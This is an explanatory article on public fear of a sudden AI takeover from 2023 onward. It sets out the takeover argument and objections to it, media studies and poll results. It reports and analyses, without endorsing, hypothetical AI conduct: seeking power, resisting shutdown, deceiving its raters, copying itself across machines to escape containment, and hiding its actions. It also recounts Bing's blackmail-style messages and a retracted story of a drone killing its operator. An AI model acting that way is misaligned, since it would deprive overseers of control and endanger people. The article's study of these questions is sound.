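# Public fear of a sudden AI takeover in 2023 and its place in company discussions of language-model risk

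## What is a sudden AI takeover, and what was new in 2023?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting power over human affairs against people's wishes. A sudden takeover would take days or months, too fast for people to notice and correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 expert review of the evidence, traces the worry to founding figures of computing such as Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. For decades it was mostly confined to researchers, philosophers and novelists.

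In 2023 the idea of a sudden AI takeover reached a much wider public. Chatbots were arriving in ordinary workplaces, and many people with no background in AI began to say they feared machines would escape human control. It is harder to establish how far that fear entered companies' own discussions of risk, because little direct evidence of those discussions exists.

### From text predictor to chatbot

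Each of these chatbots runs on a language model, a program that learns to predict the next piece of text. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers run an enormous body of text through the network. At each point the network gives a probability to every piece of text that might come next, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the piece that did come next would have received a slightly higher probability. Training minimises the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct continuation. For a leading model this takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. Nobody writes in the rules of grammar or chess; the weights come to capture whatever regularities help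 with prediction. Developers can neither fully predict nor fully control how the finished model will behave.

A model at this stage continues text, so it may not answer a question it is given. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained models to respond to requests. People first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained the model further on those. Other people then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second round of training rewarded the kinds of answers they ranked highly. Human evaluators preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion weights to those of the ordinary GPT-3 model with 175 billion, although the smaller model still made simple mistakes.

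The chatbot is the product built around the model. ChatGPT, for instance, adds a chat window, filters for harmful content, web access and links to other software. Developers can also run a model in a loop, with a memory and tools that let it browse, write code or place orders, and they call the result an agent. The difference matters in discussions of takeover because an agent with permission to rent cloud computers has many more ways to affect the world than a customer service chatbot that only returns text.

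### The argument for takeover

Two of the argument's premises come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to his orthogonality thesis, a system with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, so an intelligent system need not share human values. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

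One of Bostrom's examples is a system whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Even if it placed no value on its own survival, the system would have reason to resist being switched off or having its goal rewritten, because either would stop the counting. It would also have reason to seek more computers and money, which would speed up the count. The system would not need to be malicious, afraid or conscious for this reasoning to apply.

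Joseph Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, built a full argument on this base in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It has six premises, all about the period up to 2070:

1. People become able, at a bearable cost, to build systems that beat the best humans at tasks which bring power (science, strategy, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what having power would do for those plans.
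2. Strong incentives exist to build and use such systems.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways turn out to be much harder to build than systems that do, but that look attractive enough to use anyway.
4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. The problem grows until practically all of humanity has lost power for good.
6. That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

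Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the results. With this method, a long argument can have a low total probability even when each step is likely. For example, six steps at 60 per cent each give just under 5 per cent. His own total was also about 5 per cent, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent. He called the figure subjective and highly unstable, and it is best read as one careful person's judgement.

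It may be hard to build an AI system that does not seek power, because a system can be competent and still pursue the wrong goal. Researchers call this misalignment. In a March 2022 talk, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, Carlsmith distinguished this from incompetence by contrasting an employee who steals the firm's money in some ingenious way with one who gives a bad presentation. Chatbot training shows how misalignment might arise. Raters reward the answers they approve of, but approval is only a proxy for quality, and a system far more capable than its raters might win approval by deceiving them.

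Small experiments support the claim that training can give an AI system an aim other than the one its developers intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers any more correct. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. These experiments don't show that an unintended aim will involve power over people.

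The last step is that a system which outmatches people could get the resources and avoid the shutdown. Carlsmith compares this with a nuclear meltdown, where the contamination is dangerous and hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it up. A strategic system might work against the people trying to contain it by hiding what it does, breaking into other computers, or earning and stealing money. A laboratory that catches a system opening a Bitcoin wallet can turn it off, but this becomes much harder if the system has already copied itself onto an unknown number of machines around the world.

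### What "sudden" adds

None of the six premises is about speed, though Carlsmith noted that people often assume otherwise. He separated several ideas that are often grouped together. AI capabilities might grow very fast, or faster than past trends would suggest, or in a way that puts one actor far ahead of everyone else. AI might speed up AI research in general (an "intelligence explosion"), or one system might repeatedly improve itself. He thought any of these would make matters worse, but that serious risk could arise without any of them. For example, many systems of roughly equal ability could together push humans aside, with no single one in charge.

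Aircraft became safe after many crashes, but a sudden AI takeover would leave no chance to learn from failure. People who fear one believe that the first failure of a sufficiently powerful system would also remove the ability to correct it. Slower progress should bring what Carlsmith called warning shots, such as weaker systems that lie or break out of a test environment and get caught. He doubted that warnings would be enough. Climate change, for example, remains unsolved even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and were approaching consensus on the problem in the 1980s.

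### Where the objections fall

Three months before ChatGPT appeared, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts published *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). It groups objections to the argument that AI poses an existential risk ("x-risk") by which step of the argument they deny.

Some deny that capable systems will pursue goals as relentlessly as the argument supposes. A machine could reliably tidy a house using many fixed responses, with no tendency to look for strange new ways to do it. Grace thought that people might mostly want systems like GPT, which turn an input into an output and stop. Developers have since begun selling agents for research, software engineering and customer service, so that part of the objection looks weaker. The rest of the objection still holds, because an agent can pursue a goal without pursuing it relentlessly.

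Other objections accept that AI systems will have goals but deny that those goals will be disastrous. Grace observed that AI systems learned to draw human faces without leaving off the nose, and might learn human values about as well. Their values would only need to be close enough to human ones to avoid disaster, though nobody knows how close that is.

Some writers also questioned whether most goals favour grabbing power. Grace said that she had many goals, and that taking over the universe would take far too much effort to be a sensible way to reach any of them. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* to work out what an agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. He found that such an agent would lean towards preserving those desires, as Bostrom expected, and towards choices that leave less to chance or keep more options open. He saw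 no reason to think it more likely than not that the agent would seek survival or resources. These results depend heavily on the set-up, because money and computing power are useful largely for the options they keep open.

Grace thought the claim that a superior system would overpower humanity confuses one clever mind with a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with a scientist as brilliant as John von Neumann among them. She also argued against suddenness in particular, because feedback loops run at very different rates and technology has long helped people improve technology without progress becoming explosive. She concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but she could not see how anyone would find it overwhelmingly likely.

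*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, emphasises the safeguards people build around an AI system. Engineers already know how to limit a program's access to the minimum it needs, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop a process when it crosses a safety limit. If such defences hold, a misaligned system does not become a catastrophic one, and Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. Someone who believes the takeover argument would answer that the defences have to hold against a system actively trying to get round them.

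These objections apply to different steps, so a person can think without contradiction that a gradual takeover is possible and a sudden one is far-fetched.

### Five fears that sound alike

"AI is going to take over" can refer to different events. Loss of control is a broad term for any situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it more strictly, for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It also distinguishes a passive form, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they lose control without any system resisting them. Takeover is the extreme form of loss of control. "Rogue AI" is the popular name for a system that acts on its own against its makers' or users' intentions, and it could mean anything on this scale.

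An AI takeover would not necessarily cause human extinction. Humans could survive with as little say in what happens to them as chimpanzees have now, an outcome Carlsmith counted as a catastrophe. Extinction could also happen without a takeover, for instance if people used AI to help design a deadly virus.

That last case would be misuse, where a person intends the harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives a more everyday example, in which a criminal has a model write persuasive emails to steal passwords. The model does what the user asks and has no way to tell that the emails are part of a fraud.

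Job loss involves no failure of control, because an employer decides to use a system for work that people used to do, and the system does it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that AI could affect tasks in around 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies, which measures exposure rather than forecasting redundancies. It also cites evidence that four months after ChatGPT's release, it had reduced writing jobs on one online labour platform by 2 per cent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent.

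### November 2022 to November 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and users soon published hostile messages from it, including one that began "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you". On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model. Google and Microsoft announced AI assistants for their office software that same week, and Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public on 21 March. The pause letter, published the next day, called for a six-month halt to training the most powerful systems. By the end of the month a programmer had published Auto-GPT, which ran GPT-4 in a loop as a crude agent. The extinction statement, published on 30 May, said in a single sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

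Products for companies came later in the year. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise on 28 August, Google put its assistant for documents and email on general sale the next day, and Microsoft released Microsoft 365 Copilot to large businesses on 1 November. Many employees had started using AI tools before their employers provided them. National surveys of working-age adults in the United States show that people took up this kind of AI faster than the personal computer or the internet at a comparable point after launch.

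Most of these new users were non-specialists, people who neither build nor study AI systems. This group includes most office staff, programmers who use a chatbot every day to write code but have never trained a model, and most chief executives, who could buy a chatbot for the whole firm or ban it without knowing much about how it worked.

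## How did the fear reach people outside AI research?

The fear reached people outside AI research mostly through the news. In April 2023, about half of the American voters in a Fox News poll were "not very" or "not at all" familiar with programs like ChatGPT, according to a Columbia Journalism Review article on US coverage. Many people probably read that AI might end humanity before they had used a chatbot.

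### The warnings of spring 2023

The idea had reached news-stands by February, while reporters were still covering the odd behaviour of Bing's chatbot "Sydney". A TIME cover story told readers that future AIs able to improve themselves rapidly "could potentially wipe out humanity". Techdirt's *Overwhelmed By All The Generative AI Headlines?* (2023) cited that line as an example of bad coverage.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published the pause letter on 22 March. Its signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers behind modern neural networks. Two of the letter's four questions were about takeover. They asked whether to build nonhuman minds that might replace us and whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization". The other two were about propaganda and the automation of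 jobs, so a person could support the pause without believing in takeover. A week later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of the takeover argument, wrote in TIME that a six-month pause was too little and the work should stop altogether.

On 1 May the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. Hinton had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks, and he said he had resigned so that he could talk freely about the dangers. He had once thought that machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer believed that. His warning was harder to dismiss than the letter because he had helped to invent the technology and had just given up a job in it. He also said that Google had acted responsibly, so he was not a typical whistleblower.

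Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May. He said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and he asked for an agency to license the most powerful models. The Telegraph's headline was "AI threatens 'significant harm', admits chatbot boss", with a second line about a "risk of catastrophe". *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'* (Roe and Perkins, 2023), a study of British headlines, notes that the headline leaves out who or what would be harmed.

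The extinction statement followed on 30 May. It listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The warning seemed strange to non-specialists because some of them ran the companies that were building the systems. Pollsters soon began asking the public whether they agreed with the statement.

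In late May, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing and operations for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. Its human operator sometimes refused permission to fire, so the drone killed the operator. When the trainers took points away for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. Reports of the talk spread on 1 and 2 June. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment, though he still considered the outcome plausible.

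The drone story illustrates the same idea as Bostrom's example of a sand-counting system, but with missiles, and someone who had never heard of instrumental convergence could follow it in three sentences. It also seemed to describe an actual incident, which the earlier warnings lacked, but the incident never happened. It is unknown how many readers of the first version saw the correction.

Within days, newspapers were quoting an adviser to Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, who said that within two years AI could become powerful enough to kill many people, according to a University of Nottingham blog post.

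Each of these cases made news because of what someone had said, and no AI system had escaped human control. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument that Neri and Cozman made in 2019, well before ChatGPT, that experts' public statements can amplify awareness of existential risk, and that this awareness may owe more to expert discussion than to actual incidents. The spring of 2023 fits that description closely. The experts may still have been right, since a warning has to come before the event it describes, but non-specialists had little to go on except the credibility of the people speaking.

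### A fear with a history

Fear of losing control of AI had been rising in the press for years. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) searched everything the New York Times published between January 1986 and mid-2016, more than three million articles, and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid workers marked the hopes and fears in each paragraph. The share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the data. One such article appeared in 2009, when computer scientists met to discuss whether to limit research that might lead to loss of human control. By 2010–2015, "doomsday" was among the keywords most closely associated with AI articles.

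The increase started from a low base. The workers found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average. Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph even if only one of the three workers had marked it as mentioning this fear. When they checked that rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, about one label in five was wrong. Optimistic articles also outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout. Still, the trend does not seem to be limited to one newspaper, because the same fear took up a growing share of AI comments on the online forum Reddit between 2010 and 2015.

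Fast and Horvitz's data stop six years before ChatGPT. The University of Nottingham post partly fills the gap with a news database search that found over 2,000 English-language articles since 2005 on AI and "existential risk", with interest picking up from about 2017. So the story was already familiar to the public in 2023, but people were now hearing it far more often and from more eminent figures.

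### What the coverage contained

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, published in the six months on either side of ChatGPT's launch. The number of articles rose from 132 a month to 842, a little over sixfold. Their abstract gives the rise as tenfold, which these counts don't support. They used software to label each sentence about AI with the kind of situation it describes, such as a warning or a person at risk. The share of articles containing at least one sentence of a kind they associated with danger rose from 37.7 per cent before the launch to 44.8 per cent afterwards.

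Given the volume of articles, that works out to about 50 a month that mentioned danger before ChatGPT and nearly 380 after, more than seven times as many. The tone of a typical article shifted somewhat, but the increase in number was the bigger change for a regular reader of these sites.

Most of those articles may not have been about takeover. Two annotators each read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from before the launch and half from after. The share in which AI itself was the source of danger rose from about a third to about two thirds. Much of that increase came from sentences about fraud, cheating and abuse, and from sentences that mentioned "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without explanation. These unexplained mentions roughly doubled, to between 28 and 31 per cent of the sample. Readers who already had *The Terminator* in mind could have taken them to mean takeover, although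 nobody has shown how many did.

Roe and Perkins had a similar difficulty with their 671 British headlines from January to May 2023. They put 248 (37 per cent) under "impending danger" and 89 under useful things AI could do. The "impending danger" category is broader than doomsday coverage, though people sometimes cite the 37 per cent as a measure of it. The category includes "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk", a story about employment, as well as takeover material such as Musk's warning of "annihilation", which the Independent ran in a headline about his plan to launch his own chatbot.

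Not every newspaper became more alarmed. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024) scored 1,682 headlines from ten European and American papers on an index of "AI anxiety". After ChatGPT's launch, the index rose by about 11 per cent overall, but it rose by 61 per cent in the five regional papers and fell by 7 per cent in the five national ones. Papers that had seldom covered AI before tended to show larger increases. Positive headlines outnumbered negative ones before and after the launch. The index may be an imprecise measure of fear, since it gives points for questions, pronouns and easy wording as well as for mentions of AI escaping control.

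*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) comes closest to a direct count of takeover coverage. The study used GPT-4o to summarise and sort the harms described in English-language articles that national news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the 16,312 articles that reported some harm from AI, 7.24 per cent raised existential risks, a category that included extinction, loss of control and misaligned systems. Societal risks, chiefly economic damage and political deception, appeared in 50.6 per cent, and legal and rights issues such as privacy and discrimination in 32.9 per cent. The existential share was higher in right-leaning outlets (9.1 per cent) than in left-leaning ones (6.8 per cent), and it reached 9 per cent in Europe and the Middle East.

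Counting articles gives a front-page story the same weight as one on page 17, so the 7 per cent figure may understate how much people noticed. Paywalls and dead links also kept Allaham and colleagues from reading about three quarters of the articles they had identified, and Ryazanov and colleagues left out subscription sites. Executives may well have got their AI news from the subscription newspapers that these samples missed.

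### Does reading about catastrophe make people fear it?

ChatGPT could have increased both coverage and worry without either causing the other. Testing whether coverage causes worry requires randomly assigning what people read. Hoes and Gilardi did this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 American participants; the second, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans. All came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the samples were balanced for ideology and gender.

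In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential threats from AI, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Depending on the experiment, all participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

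The table shows the effects of the existential headlines. The last column is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large by chance, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
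| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Reading five headlines raised people's ratings of what AI could do by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The result held in a second sample, though it was weaker on the ten-point scale. The effect is small, and judging what AI could do is different from being afraid of it. Participants in the third experiment still thought AI less capable of causing existential harm than immediate harm, and less likely to cause it.

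A longer and more personal exposure gave similar results. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, answered questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it, and 54 did not change it.

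This audience was nothing like the public. People had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 93 per cent of them agreed with the extinction statement before Soares spoke. About 180 people attended, but the comparison covers only half of them. There was no control group, the speaker helped to write up the results, and some people may have given a higher number out of politeness. Responses also varied with prior knowledge. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, whereas none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. The warnings of 2023 reached unusually many newcomers, who may be easier to persuade in general, but 15 people at a Harvard book talk are weak evidence of that.

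We can't tell from either study what effect a year of news had. By February 2024 the control group in the first experiment had lived through the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the drone story, so the experiment compared people who had seen a great deal of this material with people who had seen the same plus five more headlines. The measured effect could therefore be smaller than the effect on someone new to the idea. Rewriting everything in the style of the New York Times may also have removed some of the alarm that a tabloid would have conveyed.

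The survey may also overstate the effect of headlines. Hoes and Gilardi collected their ratings within the survey, and a shift in opinion caused by a headline may have faded within days. Outside an experiment, people also skip stories, read rebuttals, and talk to colleagues who dismiss the fear. Multiplying a quarter of a point by the number of headlines in 2023 therefore wouldn't give a reliable estimate of their total effect. Repetition might also affect salience, or how readily AI comes to mind when nobody has asked about it. These surveys hardly measure salience, because their ratings record how concerned people are when asked.

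### The charge of distraction

Many critics thought talk of an AI takeover drew attention away from other problems. In June 2023 Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, called it a "ghost story" that was distracting from the problems regulators needed to solve. The same month the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday and wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes this passage. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said that dwelling on hypothetical harms moved money and legislators' time away from existing ones. Experts interviewed before ChatGPT's release for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had already worried that stories of superintelligence might distract from more pressing issues.

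Executives made the argument as well. Aidan Gomez, who runs the language-model company Cohere, called it absurd to spend all our time debating extinction, and Nick Clegg of Meta warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out nearer problems. *Nature*'s editors had suggested that doomsday talk suited the technology companies, but evidently some people in those companies disagreed.

Part of the charge is that people can worry about only so much, so fear of extinction leaves them less concerned about bias or fraud. Hoes and Gilardi tested this, and their results mostly count against it. The existential headlines did not reliably lower participants' concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they made participants think AI more capable of causing them. The one result that favors the critics came from the second experiment, in which participants who had read about existential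 threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After adjustment, that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. There was no such drop in the third, larger experiment. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Buolamwini's version is about institutions, so surveys of individuals cannot settle it. Although people can worry about two risks at once, a committee has limited time to consider them. For this reason, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human-like, treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

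Some events in the second half of 2023 suggest that talk of extinction did not draw attention away from AI's present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, at the end of October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more catastrophic dangers. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League 1.33 million dollars over three years, more than double its previous grant, and in November ten American foundations promised over 200 million dollars for work on present harms. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November points the other way, since three of its four discussions of risk were about catastrophic dangers. Its organisers said that global dangers suited a global meeting and that countries could handle bias and misinformation through existing channels. None of this shows what governments and foundations would have done if nobody had mentioned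 extinction.

It is hard to tell whether fear of AI brought in investment or investment caused the fear. One premise of the distraction argument, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT brought in the investment and the pace of investment then worried people. Even if talk of extinction did bring in money, that would not show that the money drew attention away from present harms.

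News coverage still focused mostly on present harms. Allaham and colleagues found that societal risks appeared in about seven times as many articles as existential ones. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue from existing research and a test of messages on 1,063 people that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public pressure, and that people respond more to talk of jobs, relationships and mental health. They work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI, so they had good reason to hope that the most dramatic message would work.

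## How many people were worried, in 2023 and since?

On 3 April 2023, twelve days after the pause letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Forty-six per cent said they were concerned (19 per cent very and 27 per cent somewhat), 23 per cent were not very concerned, 17 per cent were not at all concerned, and 13 per cent were not sure. The United States has roughly 260 million adults, so 46 per cent would be about 120 million people, of whom fewer than 50 million were very concerned.

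YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens almost the same question on 7–11 April. It changed the earlier questions because critics had suggested that those in the first poll might have turned people against AI. YouGov again found 46 per cent, and another firm, Conjointly, got similar results.

### Other polls of 2023

Between 9 and 15 May, after Hinton's resignation but before Altman's appearance in the Senate, Reuters and the pollster Ipsos asked 4,415 American adults whether AI put humanity at risk. Sixty-one per cent agreed, 22 per cent disagreed and 17 per cent were unsure. The Reuters story, published by Daily Maverick as *AI threatens humanity’s future, say 61% of Americans*, refers to risks to humanity in one place and a threat to civilisation in another. Both descriptions are much broader than extinction, and someone who expected AI to wreck elections or the labour market could have agreed.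 The 15-point gap between this result and YouGov's is therefore not evidence that worry rose during April.

The AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation, reported even higher numbers from a 2023 poll of American voters. Seventy-six per cent believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, 86 per cent believed it could accidentally cause a catastrophe, and 70 per cent agreed with the extinction statement. Respondents only had to think something possible to agree that it "could eventually" happen.

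These polls all took place after the pause letter had made the news, so they don't show how much worry ChatGPT and the warnings had added. A broader question from the Pew Research Center is more useful here because Pew had also asked it before the letter. In December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, 38 per cent of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. By August 2023 the figure was 52 per cent. That is a large rise for eight months, but the question didn't mention catastrophe, and much of the new concern may have been about cheating, fakes or jobs.

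Outside the United States, nervousness about AI varied by country. In an Ipsos survey of 31 countries in May and June 2023, an average of 52 per cent of people agreed that products and services using AI made them nervous. Majorities agreed in Britain and Australia, but only about a quarter did in Japan. The question was again about AI in general, and nervousness is milder than fear of extinction.

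### One question over three years

Pollsters can measure change only by asking the same question again, as YouGov has done with its question about the end of the human race.

| Poll | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 (20,810 people) | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 (1,989 people) | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 (1,110 people) | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 (1,112 people) | 43% |
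| 31 March–2 April 2026 (1,099 people) | 45% |

When YouGov (2023) asked again in November, after months of warnings, the share who were concerned had fallen by three points. The share who were not concerned had risen from 40 to 47 per cent, mostly because more people were "not at all" concerned.

Worry then fell further, to 36 per cent at the end of 2024, the lowest figure in the table, according to *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*, MarketingProfs' summary of YouGov's results, written for marketers. By June 2025 it had risen back to 43 per cent (YouGov 2025). The next spring, YouGov (2026) found 18 per cent very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned, almost the same split as three years earlier.

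Some of these changes could be due to chance. YouGov puts the margin of error of a poll of about 1,100 people at roughly 4 points. Because both polls can be off, the margin on the difference between two of them is larger, about 5.7 points (√(4² + 4²)). The seven-point rise from December 2024 to June 2025 is just outside that margin. The two-point rise from then to April 2026 and the one-point gap between April 2023 and April 2026 are well inside it. The polls' methods also differ a little, since the first two took a day each and covered adults, while the last two ran for several days and covered adult citizens.

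Americans became steadily more familiar with AI over these years, but their worry about extinction fell and then rose again. That pattern is hard to explain if familiarity either calms people or frightens them.

Gallup and Bentley University have repeatedly asked Americans whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40 per cent said more harm in 2023, 31 per cent in 2025 and 39 per cent in 2026. In 2026, only 9 per cent said more good, and 52 per cent said equal amounts. The similar pattern in YouGov's series might be a coincidence, since Gallup's question is not about extinction, but both series had returned to about their 2023 levels by 2026.

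Polling series that began later seem to show a more dramatic rise in worry. The share of Americans who told YouGov that AI's effects on society would be negative rose from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 47 per cent in June 2025, and was 46 per cent in April 2026. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) describes a March poll by Quinnipiac University in which 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than in April 2025. Both series start near the low point of the longer ones, so they leave out the fall in worry that came before the rise.

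In February and March 2026 YouGov asked 2,177 people how concerned they were that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, and 41 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. The question is nearly identical to those in the table, but it doesn't name AI, and respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons. Adding the figure to the table could mislead readers, because it would look like a small dip just before April.

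### The polls of autumn 2026

The danger was in the news again in September 2026. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) mentions a researcher who had just left Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Amodei had called on the leading American companies to slow down together, and Musk and Altman had endorsed the idea. Several pollsters ran surveys within about a month.

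For Politico's poll, the London firm Public First asked 2,064 adults online on 13–15 September how great the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent said it was almost certain, 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent called it moderate. So 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk, but only 37 per cent rated it higher than moderate. Landymore notes that 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none.

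CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published the same week, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In late September, the communications firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about "superintelligent" AI, defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 61 per cent thought people would keep little or no control over such a system, and 58 per cent opposed companies building one. The question about control comes closer to takeover than any of the others, but a voter could expect people to lose control of a superintelligent system and still doubt that anyone will ever build one.

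The highest figure was 73 per cent. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 38 per cent of American adults were very concerned, and 35 per cent somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Unlike that question, a second one separated misuse from takeover. When asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Because respondents had to pick one, some who chose misuse may fear the agents nearly as much.

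In a poll published in October by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the speed was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), which carries the AP's report, quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota. His main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody". A poll that counts worried people would not separate these two fears.

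A poll taken a few months earlier, between 29 May and 3 June, appears to show much less alarm than these results. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The news may have been quieter then, but the voters also had to call extinction likely, which is a much stronger statement than saying they were concerned about it.

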